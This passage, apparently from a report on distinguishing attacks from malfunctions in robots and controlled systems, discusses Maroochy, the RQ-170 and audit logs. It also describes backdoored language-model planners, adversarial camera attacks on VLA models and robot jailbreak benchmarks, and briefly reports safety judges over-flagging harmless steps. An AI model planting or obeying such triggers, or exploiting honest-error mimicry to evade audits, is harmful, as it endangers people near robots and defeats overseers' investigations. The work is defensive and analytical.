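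Bluetooth works only at close range, so it does not easily explain incidents in three distant cities within days. A leaked password works from anywhere, but a new password should have shut out an intruder who knew only the old one, unless Ecovacs' service left the intruder logged in. Either explanation involves an attack, but which one is right affects whether owners or the company should have prevented it.

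If the intruders used leaked passwords, the service treated them as authorised users. A valid login therefore does not show that the owner gave permission. Nobody seems to have publicly identified the people behind the voices.

### Maroochy: from installation error to conviction

The best-documented case in which engineers first suspected a malfunction involves sewage pumps, not robots. In early 2000, a new radio-controlled system for 142 pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia, began to fail. Pumps stopped, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. Until late January, the system had never had more than three or four faults a day, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

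*Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* reports that people at first found it easier to blame installation errors. This was a sensible guess for a new system, and the contractor, Hunter Watertech, tested it by reinstalling all the software and checking the system. The settings at the pumping stations still kept changing in ways that the system could not have produced by itself.

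The system had kept no log of its radio traffic, so Hunter Watertech installed a program to record it. An employee named Yager traced false messages to station 14, went there, and found the station in working order with no sign of tampering. He then changed its identification number from 14 to 3, so any later message from "station 14" had to come from another device.

On 16 March such messages arrived, and Yager blocked them for a while. The intruder then switched to number 1. A broken station can send nonsense under its own number, but it cannot use a number it no longer has, and a fault does not change the number when someone blocks the old one. Hunter Watertech now knew that a person was behind the faults but did not yet know who, and ten days later 800,000 litres of sewage overflowed.

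The same trick could work for a fleet of robots. If a robot seems to be sending wrong commands to the others, its operators can give it a new identity and watch whether anything still arrives under the old one. They would have to allow for delayed messages and devices that missed the change.

Suspicion fell on Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation for Hunter Watertech, resigned in December 1999 and then failed to get a job with the council. On the evening of 23 April, someone using the number 4 disabled the alarms at four stations. The police, who had Boden under surveillance, stopped his car about an hour after the last intrusion and found:

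- a pumping-station computer set to number 4, whose serial number showed that it belonged to Hunter Watertech
- a two-way radio tuned to the network's frequencies
- a laptop with Hunter Watertech's program for changing the stations' settings, which had no other practical use

The laptop's start-up and shut-down times were consistent with the attacks that Yager had logged. This kind of match can be strong evidence. Suppose an unrelated laptop is on for a fifth of all evening hours. If the evenings are independent, the chance that it happens to be on during attacks on eight separate evenings is $0.2^8$, or about 3 in a million. The match connects the attacks with the laptop but does not show who was using it. At Maroochy, finding Boden in the car with the equipment helped to connect him with the attacks.

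Boden's defence was that malfunctions or mistakes by council staff could have caused some of the messages. He pointed to three sets of identical messages sent on one day from the numbers 000, 099 and 004. The prosecution attributed only those from 004 to him, and two engineers explained that people trying to repair the damage had sent the others. A technician who resets a robot's settings after an accident could also easily leave traces that look just like an attack.

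Abrams and Weiss mention evidence that the problems associated with the attack ceased with Boden's arrest, whereas Idaho National Laboratory reports that the number of faults did not return to normal until October because damage to the system had built up. Both can be true if new interference stopped at once but the existing damage took months to repair. An investigator who looked only at the daily number of faults could have wrongly concluded that Boden was not responsible.

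The charges show how a court separates the four questions. The summary in Queensland Judgments lists 26 convictions for a computer offence that required the prosecution to prove a lack of consent and an "intent to cause detriment or damage", as well as the act itself. The false station numbers are particularly strong evidence of intent, because a former engineer who only wanted to test the pumps would have had no reason to pose as a station, or to pick another number when someone blocked the first.

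Boden received two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss write that his appeal failed, but in May 2002 the appeal court allowed it in part. The court considered whether the evidence had entitled the jury to reach its verdicts, and set aside six convictions. Proving that someone carried out a series of attacks does not prove that they caused every incident in the series.

### The RQ-170: two accounts of one landing

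In other cases the dispute is about the cause itself. In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170, an American stealth drone that had come down largely intact about 225 kilometres inside the country. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* gives the account of an unnamed engineer who was working on the captured aircraft. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions. By his account, the drone landed in Iran while calculating that it was at its home base in Afghanistan.

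US officials blamed a malfunction. One of their reasons, according to Dawn, was that the drone was programmed to return to base if it lost its data link. This is a good argument against jamming alone, but not against the engineer's account, in which false positions led the drone to the wrong place as it tried to return to base.

The condition of the aircraft does not settle the matter either. Iran argued that a drone that had failed would have suffered more damage. American experts replied that the banners covering the landing gear in the television pictures suggested a rough landing. The engineer said the drone had damaged its underside on touchdown because the landing site and the home base differed in altitude by a few metres.

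The experts' better argument was that such an attack would be very hard. *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, explains that Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft, jam an encrypted GPS signal at high altitude, and replace it with a false one that the drone accepted. Some engineers also pointed out that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by measuring its own movements, without satellites. These points lower the prior probability of an attack, although a former US Navy specialist in electronic warfare thought an attacker could redirect a drone by manipulating its GPS.

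The US Air Force has said it knows what caused the loss of the drone. SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone* reports that General Norton Schwartz, then its chief of staff, was certain that Iran had nothing to do with it but would not give details. An investigation had considered a combination of pilot error and technical malfunctions. News Tribune reports that officials believed the drone came down by itself after its controllers lost contact, and Iran only collected it, whole or in large pieces.

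Iran has the aircraft and any data left in its memory, and the United States has the data it received before losing contact. Each side has an interest in its own version, and neither seems to have published data that would let outsiders check it. If someone did spoof the drone, there is little doubt about who did it or that it was deliberate. Only the cause is disputed, unlike in the Ecovacs case, where the cause is known but not who the attackers were or how they got in.

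### Signed messages and sealed records

Yager could recognise false messages only after renaming a station by hand. *Audita*, a system Du and Chen published in August 2026, builds a check on the sender into every message. It is meant for groups of robots, planning programs and human supervisors that give one another orders. Each message contains its author's identity, the command, a list of the earlier messages that prompted it, the effect it should have, and a digital signature.

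A digital signature on a message is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A robot can therefore verify that an order came from the holder of the planner's key.

Signatures do not reveal whether messages are missing, so Audita also seals the record at regular intervals. It computes a hash of each message, which is a short fingerprint of its contents, and combines the hashes in pairs until a single one is left. For four messages with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the result is

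$$R = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\, H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

where $H$ is the function that computes a hash. The robot's manufacturer, the factory operator and the insurer can each keep a copy of $R$. If anyone later alters or removes a message, the remaining record no longer produces the same $R$. This makes the record tamper-evident: a person can still destroy evidence, but not without others noticing. The protection begins only when the record is sealed, so an intruder who deletes a message before then may escape detection.

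To test what signatures add, Du and Chen forged entries in simulated records. Without signatures, the forgeries got an innocent party blamed in all 450 trials. Audita discarded every forged entry when signatures were used, and its verdicts did not change.

### Two commands, each sufficient

After removing entries it cannot verify, Audita discards commands that had no effect on the accident, such as an order to a robot that was already locked. It then works out which of the remaining messages affected the outcome, and confirms each proposed cause by replaying the incident without it. RVPlayer uses the same kind of replay for drones, but searches for changed settings and disturbances instead of the people and programs that gave the orders.

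As with two changed settings on a drone, removing one message at a time can miss a cause. Suppose two planning programs each order a warehouse robot to speed up, and either order alone would bring the robot dangerously close to a worker. There are four possible replays:

| Planner A's order | Planner B's order | Accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Yes |
| Removed | Kept | Yes |
| Kept | Removed | Yes |
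| Removed | Removed | No |

Audita captures such joint causes with a measure called the degree of responsibility:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

$X$ is a smallest set of messages that must change together to prevent the accident, and $|X|$ is its size. $W$ contains any other messages that the replay must hold at their recorded values for the test to work. If a party's messages appear in several such sets, Audita uses the highest value.

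Here $X$ contains both orders and $W$ is empty, so each planner's degree of responsibility is $1/(2+0)$, or one half. With three sufficient orders, it would be one third.

The degrees need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of the blame. If a robot hits someone because a planner told it to move and a supervisor failed to order a halt, changing either would have prevented the accident, so each has a degree of 1. In the example with two planners, the dispatcher that passed on the orders and the robot that carried them out also have a degree of 1, because the accident required both. Audita marks them as conduits, which means they only relayed what others had decided.

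A small physical difference can change the result. If the messages were the same but a lock kept planner B's order from having any effect, planner A's degree would rise to 1 and planner B's would fall to 0. A method that uses only the text of the messages must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets at least one wrong.

### A separate test for breach

A party with a high degree of responsibility is not necessarily guilty, and an attacker can arrange for an innocent party to have one. Suppose a hostile robot issues a dangerous order only after receiving a routine message from a certain colleague. If the replay omits that message, the hostile robot does not issue the order and nobody gets hurt. The replay correctly shows that the colleague's message was a cause, although the colleague did nothing wrong.

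Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents with this attack and a related one. The innocent party had a degree of responsibility of 1 in every incident, but Audita never found that party culpable, because it finds a party culpable only if the party both broke a duty and helped to cause the harm. The duties are rules that the operator has registered, such as a speed limit or an obligation to order a halt when a person enters. Audita assesses each party by its own messages and failures to act, and by the information it had at the time.

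The finding of culpability therefore depends heavily on the choice of rules. When Du and Chen changed only the rules and kept the facts of their incidents the same, the finding flipped in 69.8 per cent of them. If an operator leaves a speed limit out of the register, the finding for a planner could change from culpable to innocent.

In simulated incidents modelled on the accident records mentioned earlier, Audita's assignments of responsibility matched the answer key exactly, including the half-and-half split. The answer key was produced with different code but the same definition of responsibility. The result therefore shows that Audita computes this measure correctly, but not that a court would find the measure fair.

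In a further test, Du and Chen generated 300 accidents caused by the surroundings, with no culprit. Audita identified no culprit in any of them, but language models given the same accidents named one in every run, in all three question formats, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

Audita's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because no message in these accidents led to the harm, which left Audita with nobody to blame. The language models' result is more worrying for anyone who plans to give an accident log to a chatbot. The study's main model was Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024. Newer models may do better, but an investigator should not assume so without a similar test.

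The language models also did poorly when the cause was a failure to act. In 74 simulated accidents, a robot struck a maintenance worker because a supervisor had not ordered it to halt. Audita identified the omission as the cause every time. The language models named an innocent party in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, unless the list of suspects included the supervisor.

### What a signed record leaves out

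Audita's evidence comes from software, mainly a simulated facility where the same inputs always produce the same movements. Exact replays need fixed versions of every program and repeatable computations. Du and Chen have not yet tried the method on a real robot, which would not slip on a wet floor in quite the same way twice. If software behaves differently from run to run, the replays can only estimate how much removing a cause would have lowered the risk.

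The time to search for causes also roughly doubled with each additional interacting message, from about a second with eight to 62 seconds with 14. At that rate, 20 messages would take more than an hour.

The guarantees hold only if nobody has stolen a key. A signature proves that someone used a certain key, but linking it to the key's owner depends on how well the owner protected the key. Every Unitree Go2 used the same key during set-up, so a signature made with that key could not show which robot had sent a message.

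Finally, Audita requires everything that influences the robots to pass through the record. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside it, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it still blamed nobody wrongly in 1,200 trials. For robots this is the most serious limit. If someone uses a laser to hide a pallet from a LiDAR, every later message can be genuine, correctly signed and in line with the rules. Audita would then report an accident with no culprit, as it would if a reflection had hidden the pallet, so such a report does not rule out an attack.

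Du and Chen prove that when honest errors are possible, no test for breach based on the record alone can be both sound and complete, even if the record is perfect. A sound test never flags anyone who followed the rules, and a complete test flags everyone whose wrong output caused harm. Suppose a planner follows every rule and reasons consistently from the data it has, but still reaches a wrong conclusion that injures someone. A sound test must clear the planner and a complete test must flag it, so no test can be both.

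To close the gap, the auditor would need to know the right answer from some other source. Audita gives up completeness to avoid blaming an honest planner, which seems the fairer choice. But an adversary who controls a planner can exploit this by choosing a harmful output that an honest mistake could also have produced. The record is then the same whether the planner was compromised or mistaken, just as a fault-mimicking attack produces the same measurements as a real fault.

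Audita never tests for intent. Its categories of duty, breach, causation and harm come from the law of negligence, which requires only carelessness. A technician who exceeds a speed limit by mistake gets the same verdict as one who does so to injure a colleague, if their messages are the same. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, as it did from Boden's car.

### Investigating without blame

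Safety investigators often avoid the question of guilt. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes examining robot accidents the way aviation authorities examine crashes. To learn from an accident, investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They keep this work separate from punishing anyone or deciding who is liable.

Investigators can use why-because analysis, a method the computer scientist Peter Ladkin developed for complex accidents. They start from the harm and work backwards. For each event, they ask whether it would still have happened without a proposed cause. If not, they draw an arrow from the cause to the event. They then check whether the causes they have found are enough to explain the event.

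At Maroochy, sewage overflowed because the pumps were not working properly, which happened because the stations had accepted false commands. This had at least two causes: someone sent the commands, and the stations did not verify the sender. The resulting diagram includes Boden, the missing checks, and the equipment that Hunter Watertech had lost track of. The council could fix the last two without knowing Boden's name. The simple form of the test has trouble with two commands that were each sufficient, because neither passes on its own.

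Winfield and colleagues want robots to carry an "ethical black box" that records what the robot senses, does and decides, much as a flight recorder stores data about an aircraft. They imagine a care robot that wanders aimlessly instead of calling for help while an elderly woman lies on the floor. Without a recorder, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why. With one, investigators might see that the robot had detected the fall and tried to call for help, but the call had failed. They would still need other evidence to tell whether the connection was jammed or just poor, and a signed and sealed record to show that nobody had altered the data.

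A promise not to punish anyone can also help to expose an attack, because it makes silence more informative. In an invented example, a technician who raised a drone's gain by mistake admits it 80 per cent of the time if there is no threat of punishment, and an attacker admits it 5 per cent of the time. If nobody comes forward, the likelihood ratio in favour of an attack is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.20} \approx 4.8$$

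If the fear of punishment cuts the technician's rate to 20 per cent, the ratio drops to 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. But in aviation, the promise means that nobody may use information from a major accident investigation to punish individuals, so if someone confesses to sabotage, the police may have to prove it all over again.

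## Robots run by learned models

A robot controlled by a learned model can hurt someone even when all its parts work and no intruder is on its network, because the model can turn a particular input into a dangerous movement.

Robots use such models in two main ways. A language-model planner receives a task in words, such as "make coffee", and writes a list of steps for other software to carry out. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, a study of attacks on VLA models, write this as

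$$a_t = \text{VLA}(o_t, l)$$

where $o_t$ is what the sensors deliver at step $t$, $l$ is the instruction and $a_t$ is the next movement. In their experiments $a_t$ has four numbers, three for how far the hand moves along each axis and one for the gripper.

An engineer can see that a gain of 5.7 in a conventional controller is too high, but cannot check a VLA model the same way. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set together in training, and no single number represents a rule such as "keep the knife away from people". An investigator can at least check whether the model's output was the problem. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) points out that a locked or stiff joint can change how an arm moves even when the model's command stays the same. If the arm did follow its commands, the investigator has to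 find out why the model produced them.

### Crafted, natural and innocent inputs

Suppose a kitchen robot swings a knife towards someone. An adversary may have crafted the input, for example by slightly altering the camera image or adding a strange word to the instruction. Low sun on the worktop may have had the same effect without an adversary. Or the model may have correctly interpreted an innocent instruction that was dangerous to carry out in that kitchen at that moment.

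Ma and colleagues explain that in the last case, a plan can match the user's intent and still be dangerous because language conveys little about force, friction or timing. Whether a movement is safe can also depend on the physical state. Pushing a cup aside is harmless if it is empty, but not if it holds hot tea and a child is sitting behind it.

By the definitions used so far, an accident is security-induced if a crafted input caused it and ordinary if either of the other two did. But an adversary can also use an innocent-sounding instruction. Someone who knows about the tea and the child can tell the robot to clear the table, and the log will contain the same words as it would for an ordinary request.

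### A planted trigger word

In *MuTRAP* (2025), a Binghamton University paper accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues built a backdoor into a language-model planner. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In their demonstration, a robot arm given the task "serve apple herical" put a toy apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut at a toy hand lying on the table. The trigger was "herical", a meaningless word that the planner had learned to respond to with this plan.

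The attack exploits a common arrangement in which many robots share one large language model on a central server. Each robot adapts the model to its own work with a soft prompt, a short series of learned numbers that the model processes together with the instruction. The attacker trains this soft prompt or supplies the data for it, and needs no access to the central model or the robot's hardware. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

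$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x),\, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x \oplus \tau),\, y_t)\big]$$

$F$ is the central model, which stays unchanged, $x$ is the soft prompt together with an ordinary task, and $y$ is the correct plan. The first term keeps the planner's output correct on ordinary tasks, and the second pushes it toward the harmful plan $y_t$ when the trigger $\tau$ is added to the task.

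The researchers tried this on seven language models. When the task contained a trigger, the plans included 97 to 100 per cent of the intended harmful steps, compared with almost none when it didn't. In a household simulator, five compromised planners completed slightly more tasks on average than their clean versions, for example 70.7 per cent against 68.8 for Llama-2-7B. A buyer who tested such a planner on ordinary tasks would have no reason to reject it.

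Backdoors can also be triggered by accident. When the researchers trained a planner with ten triggers chosen by conventional methods, other words set off the harmful plan in up to 71.6 per cent of tests. With triggers from their own optimisation method, the rate was 2.5 per cent. A user who mistypes an instruction could therefore cause an accident at a time the attacker did not choose. The accident would still be security-induced, because an adversary planted the harmful plan.

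### Evidence with and without the training history

An investigator who has only the robot and its log will find no suspicious program, because the soft prompt is a file of numbers. If the log contains the full instruction, the investigator can replay it with and without "herical" and see that the harmful steps disappear when the word is removed. This shows that the word was a cause, but not that anyone planted the reaction, because learned models sometimes respond badly to odd words by accident.

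More replays can help separate the two. If adding "herical" to "read book" or "watch TV" produces the same knife attack, an accidental weakness is a poor explanation. The investigator can also swap the robot's soft prompt for a clean one. If the reaction vanishes, its source is the original soft prompt, because the central model is the same in both replays.

If the log contains only the plan, the investigator has to search for the trigger. In these experiments a trigger consisted of two tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, which would take 79 years to test at one per second. Accidental triggers offer a shortcut. If every random word had an independent 2.5 per cent chance of setting off the backdoor, then 120 words would be enough to expose it with a probability of

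$$1 - 0.975^{120} \approx 95\%$$

Real words may not be so independent, and a better backdoor would react to fewer of them. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that using several triggers also makes existing scanners less effective, because these tend to look for a single dominant trigger. They did not run such scanners on their planners.

If investigators have the training data, the search can take seconds. The main experiments used 5,000 training examples and, for each trigger, poisoned copies of about 500 of them (10 per cent). A text search for "herical" would find hundreds of household tasks that end in the same attack on a hand, a pattern that is very hard to explain as an honest mistake. Records of who supplied the data could then lead to a suspect.

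An attacker who did the training could hand over a clean data set instead. Investigators can check this by training a new soft prompt on that data, which needs only a single graphics card for models of this size. If the new soft prompt does not react to "herical" and the robot's soft prompt reacts every time, the robot's almost certainly did not come from that data alone.

### Screening plans for harm

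*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes a defence in which a second language model judges a plan before the robot carries it out. The model is given only the objects relevant to the plan, assesses one action at a time, and records how each action changes the surroundings. This should help it recognise harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps, such as pouring detergent into a glass and, much later, pouring the glass's contents into a coffee maker.

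To test the defence, the researchers inserted 91 hand-written harmful behaviours into ordinary household plans. When six judges read each plan as a whole, they caught between 51 and 96 per cent of the harmful plans, and at least 90 per cent of their alarms were correct. Checking step by step helped the weaker judges catch more, but some of the stronger ones became overcautious and flagged actions such as throwing away clean towels. Grok-3-mini's share of correct alarms fell from 93 to 69 per cent, while the share of harmful plans it caught hardly changed.

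These judges are older models, and current ones may well do better. But harmful plans would be far rarer in a real home than in the test, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The test also did not include plans from a planner with the MuTRAP backdoor.

The judge labels a harmful plan "malicious", which an investigator could easily misread. Altaweel and colleagues note that unsafe steps can come from an attack or from the planner's own reasoning errors. A judge given only the plan cannot distinguish between these causes, so its alarm is not evidence of an attacker, though it may prevent an injury.

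### Failures under ordinary changes

VLA models often fail when nobody is attacking them. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one thing at a time in simulated table-top tasks that many models perform almost perfectly. The full test set has 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026). The table shows success rates in per cent for two of the ten models tested in *LIBERO-Plus*, and for the newer π0.5, whose results come from *ΔWAM* (2026).

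| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 96.9 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 75.4 |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2 | 6.6 | 77.5 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 85.6 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 96.9 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 94.6 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 89.7 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 85.7 |

π0.5 is clearly more robust than π0, but its overall failure rate still rises from 3.1 per cent to 14.3 per cent when something changes. Progress is also uneven. On a benchmark for robots with two arms, the model that *ΔWAM* introduced in October 2026 succeeds in 92.2 per cent of unchanged tasks, and in 19.1 per cent when the camera has moved. *Leap-VLA* (2026), from November, reports success rates of 53.5 per cent under extreme lighting and 55.6 per cent with unfamiliar table textures for another new model.

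Changes in camera position and lighting can also make real robots fail. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot arm tried to put headphones on a stand while its camera was in an unfamiliar position. It succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts after training with several camera views, and in 14 of 30 with the paper's improved method. With the improved method, it also closed a laptop lid, which needs less precision, in all 30 attempts. In a test in *ΔWAM* with only three attempts per condition, π0.5's average progress in moving ingredients fell from 73 per cent to 10 per cent under a green lamp.

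A model can score well on tests that vary the wording of an instruction without using the instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success rates fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry on with the original task. A year later, *Leap-VLA* described the same failure in its own model. These models can disregard a clear order without any attack, and someone who sees this may suspect that an intruder has overridden the order.

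The wording of an instruction affects some models. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrasing the instruction reduced π0.5's success rate on one-armed tasks by about 19 per cent. The success rate of ACT, an older model, fell hardly at all, probably because ACT did not use the words.

All these figures count unfinished tasks, most of which hurt nobody. A robot that sets a bowl down beside the plate, for example, fails the test without endangering anyone. These benchmarks do not measure the rate of dangerous failures, which is surely much lower.

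### Counting only the excess

This fragility complicates experiments on attacks. If a specially designed sticker on the table makes a robot fail, any unfamiliar sticker might have done the same. Researchers therefore need matched benign trials, with the same robot, task and surroundings but no attack. They should attribute failures to the attack only in so far as these exceed the benign rate:

$$\text{excess} = p_{\text{attack}} - p_{\text{benign}}$$

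The following numbers are invented. A robot arm performs the same task 200 times in each of three conditions:

| On the table | Dangerous runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5% |
| A harmless sticker | 40 | 20% |
| A crafted sticker of the same size | 60 | 30% |

The crafted pattern adds 10 percentage points compared with the harmless sticker, although the last row alone would suggest a 30 per cent success rate. The 10-point estimate is uncertain, since with 200 runs per condition its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2 to 18 points.

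The excess corresponds to 20 of the 60 dangerous runs, but the rates do not show which 20. In a simulator, researchers can find out by starting two runs from exactly the same state, one with each sticker. Suppose 35 starting states lead to danger with either sticker, 25 only with the crafted one and 5 only with the harmless one. The crafted pattern then caused danger in 25 runs and prevented it in 5, a net increase of 20.

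The right control depends on the question. Comparison with a harmless sticker shows whether the pattern matters, which is what a researcher who designs patterns needs to know. After an accident, investigators need to know what would have happened without the adversary. There would have been no sticker on the table, so the bare table is the right comparison, and the excess is 25 points. That figure should include any effect an ordinary sticker would have had, because putting one up to confuse a robot is also an attack.

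### How two attack studies handle controls

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Purdue University, tests jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model accept requests it should refuse. It pairs each of 590 scenes with a harmful and a benign request. For one picture of a water bottle, the harmful request is to smash the bottle against the counter and the benign one is to put it in a drawer. The benign requests measure usefulness, because a model could get a perfect security score by refusing everything.

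The main target was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots. It accepted about 98 per cent of the benign requests and about 12 per cent of the harmful ones made without a jailbreak. A jailbreak has to beat that 12 per cent to count as effective. Pooled over all scenes, with no defence in place, the four jailbreak methods reached 9, 22, 56 and 75 per cent. The weakest therefore added nothing measurable, and the strongest added more than 60 percentage points.

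The 12 per cent is still not a rate of ordinary failures, because someone who asks a robot to ram a person is an adversary. Subtracting it from the jailbreak rate shows how much a jailbreak adds to a plain harmful request. An ordinary failure would be a dangerous response to a benign request, which this benchmark cannot detect because the model answers only "okay" or "deny" and no robot moves.

In the *ANNIE* experiments, Huang and colleagues attacked two vision-language-action (VLA) models, ACT and Baku, in nine simulated tasks by making small changes to the camera images. For each image, a separate model generated a direction in which to push the arm, and an algorithm adjusted the pixels until the VLA model's output shifted that way. An attack succeeded if the robot broke a safety limit, for example by bringing a knife too close to a person or moving an object too fast. Success rates ranged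 from 10 to 100 per cent across tasks and averaged about 58 per cent.

The paper's main results give no violation rate for the same robots without an attack, so it is unknown how many violations the attack added. The closest thing to a control is a test in which the altered images pushed the arm in random directions. The arm broke the safety limit in 10 per cent of those runs, compared with 30 per cent for a fixed direction towards the person and 50 per cent when the separate model chose the direction, so the choice of direction evidently matters. An attack prepared on a substitute model, without access to the real one's internals, succeeded in 10 per cent of runs, the same rate as random pushing, though the researchers count this as support for their method.

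They then tested the attack on a real arm instructed to cut an apple. They computed the attacked movements from recorded images and replayed them on the robot. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned the knife towards a person nearby and approached. The study reports no matching set of normal trials. Even if ten normal trials had all been safe, a difference at least this large in favour of the attack would arise by chance in about 4 per cent of such experiments if the attack had no effect. The result convincingly shows that the attack can produce dangerous motion, but it is a weak basis for estimating how often it would.

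An accident of this type would be hard to recognise from motion data. Under attack, ACT moved smoothly and stayed close to its normal movements, so the evidence would have to come from the images. Comparing the images the robot stored with those the server received would reveal changes made in transit, but not changes made inside the camera, which Huang and colleagues also consider possible. Compressing the stored images may erase such small changes.

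### Crafted inputs and ordinary errors

Some researchers have argued that the mistakes a model makes on crafted inputs are the same phenomenon as its ordinary mistakes. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued this in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) using an artificial task in many dimensions, where even a tiny error rate means that most correctly classified inputs are close to a misclassified one. Nic Ford, Gilmer and colleagues applied a similar argument to image recognition in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019).

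Suppose someone adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the $n$ numbers in an image, and the model then makes a mistake with probability $\mu$. If a flat boundary separates the mistakes from the correct answers, its distance from the original image is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1 per cent, $d$ is about 0.23. The noise itself typically moves an image with 150,000 numbers by $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or about 39. The nearest mistake is therefore more than 160 times closer to the original than a typical noisy image is. Random noise rarely points in the right direction to reach it, but an attacker can calculate that direction. On this view, tiny crafted changes work because the model still makes ordinary mistakes, and no separate defect is needed to explain them.

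The figures for VLA models support this view. An attacker can make π0 fail 84 per cent of the time by moving the camera, without calculating anything. Investigators would find only a camera out of place, which a cleaner could have knocked by accident.

The main objection is that an adversary can search for a rare mistake and then repeat it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 instruction in 100,000 produces a dangerous plan. A robot that receives 100 instructions a day would receive a dangerous one about every three years. An attacker with a copy of the planner who tests ten instructions a second would find one in less than three hours on average, and could then use it every day. The flaw in the model is the same in both cases, but an error rate measured on ordinary instructions is almost useless for estimating the risk once someone is searching for dangerous ones.

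The search can also leave evidence. If a server received thousands of slightly different versions of an instruction in the days before an accident, the one that worked was probably not sent by chance. An attacker who searches on a private copy of the model leaves no such record, and the single instruction in the robot's log could have come from anyone.

Backdoors do not fit the unified view. The compromised planners at Binghamton were no worse at ordinary tasks than the clean ones, and their reaction to the trigger word "herical" came from poisoned examples, not from mistakes that training had failed to remove. A manufacturer could remove every ordinary error from such a planner and still deliver it with the backdoor in place.

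## What depends on the verdict, and when it is not needed

If a planner makes an ordinary mistake, its manufacturer can retrain it with better examples. If it has a backdoor like the one triggered by "herical", retraining on the same data restores the backdoor, because the data still contains the poisoned examples. Barbeau and colleagues point out that in other robots, too, a repair is the correct response to a fault but does not help against an attack.

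### Repair or isolate

| | After a fault | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | Replace the part or fix the bug, test, restart | Cut its connections, copy its memory and logs, then reinstall the software from a trusted copy |
| Keys and passwords | Leave them alone | Revoke and replace them |
| A learned model | Retrain it on the conditions in which it failed | Return to a version from before the tampering and check who supplied the training data |
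| Operating limits | Tighten them, for example with a lower wind limit | Check whether someone has changed them |
| The rest of the fleet | Inspect robots with the same part, age or software | Inspect every robot the intruder could have reached |

The two responses conflict. A technician who suspects a fault will often restart the robot, which wipes its working memory, and then reinstall the software, which overwrites any program an intruder has altered. The robot may run well afterwards, but these steps destroy much of the evidence of any attack.

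The order of the steps also matters after an attack, because an intruder who still controls the robot can read any new keys the owner issues. Cutting the Wi-Fi may not be enough to isolate an infected robot. One of the two methods that Laflamme demonstrated on the Unitree G1 starts over Bluetooth, so an infected G1 also has to be out of Bluetooth range of the other robots.

Isolating a robot is also risky, because a remote operator can no longer help it. A drone has to land before anyone can safely disconnect it.

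### The cost of each mistake

Hunter Watertech first treated the attack at Maroochy as an installation error and reinstalled all the software. That was a reasonable test, but it didn't stop the intruder, and 800,000 litres of sewage overflowed some weeks later. Daniel Swenson rebooted his robot vacuum cleaner and changed the password, but strangers got into it again.

An attack that is mistaken for a fault can also spread to other robots. Worn bearings usually fail in one robot at a time, but an intruder with a method that works on one G1 can use it on every G1 with the same software.

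Mistaking a malfunction for an attack leaves the defect in place. If the operator of the Melbourne drone show had blamed a jammer, it might have paid for guards and a monitoring station, flown again in the same wind and lost another few hundred drones. A false verdict of sabotage can also ruin an innocent employee or competitor.

An invented example shows how to weigh these mistakes against each other. A company has 200 delivery robots, and one of them has driven into a pedestrian. Repairing the robot costs 5,000 euros. The full response to an attack, with the whole fleet offline for a day, costs 60,000. If there was an attack and the company only repairs the robot, it expects further accidents costing 2 million euros. If there was a fault and the company responds only to an attack, it expects further accidents costing 200,000, because the fault affects fewer robots. With $p$ as the probability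 of an attack, the expected costs in thousands of euros are

$$C_{\text{repair}} = 5 + 2000\,p, \qquad C_{\text{attack}} = 60 + 200\,(1-p), \qquad C_{\text{both}} = 65$$

| Probability of an attack | Repair only | Attack response only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 258 | 65 |
| 2% | 45 | 256 | 65 |
| 10% | 205 | 240 | 65 |
| 50% | 1,005 | 160 | 65 |
| 99% | 1,985 | 62 | 65 |

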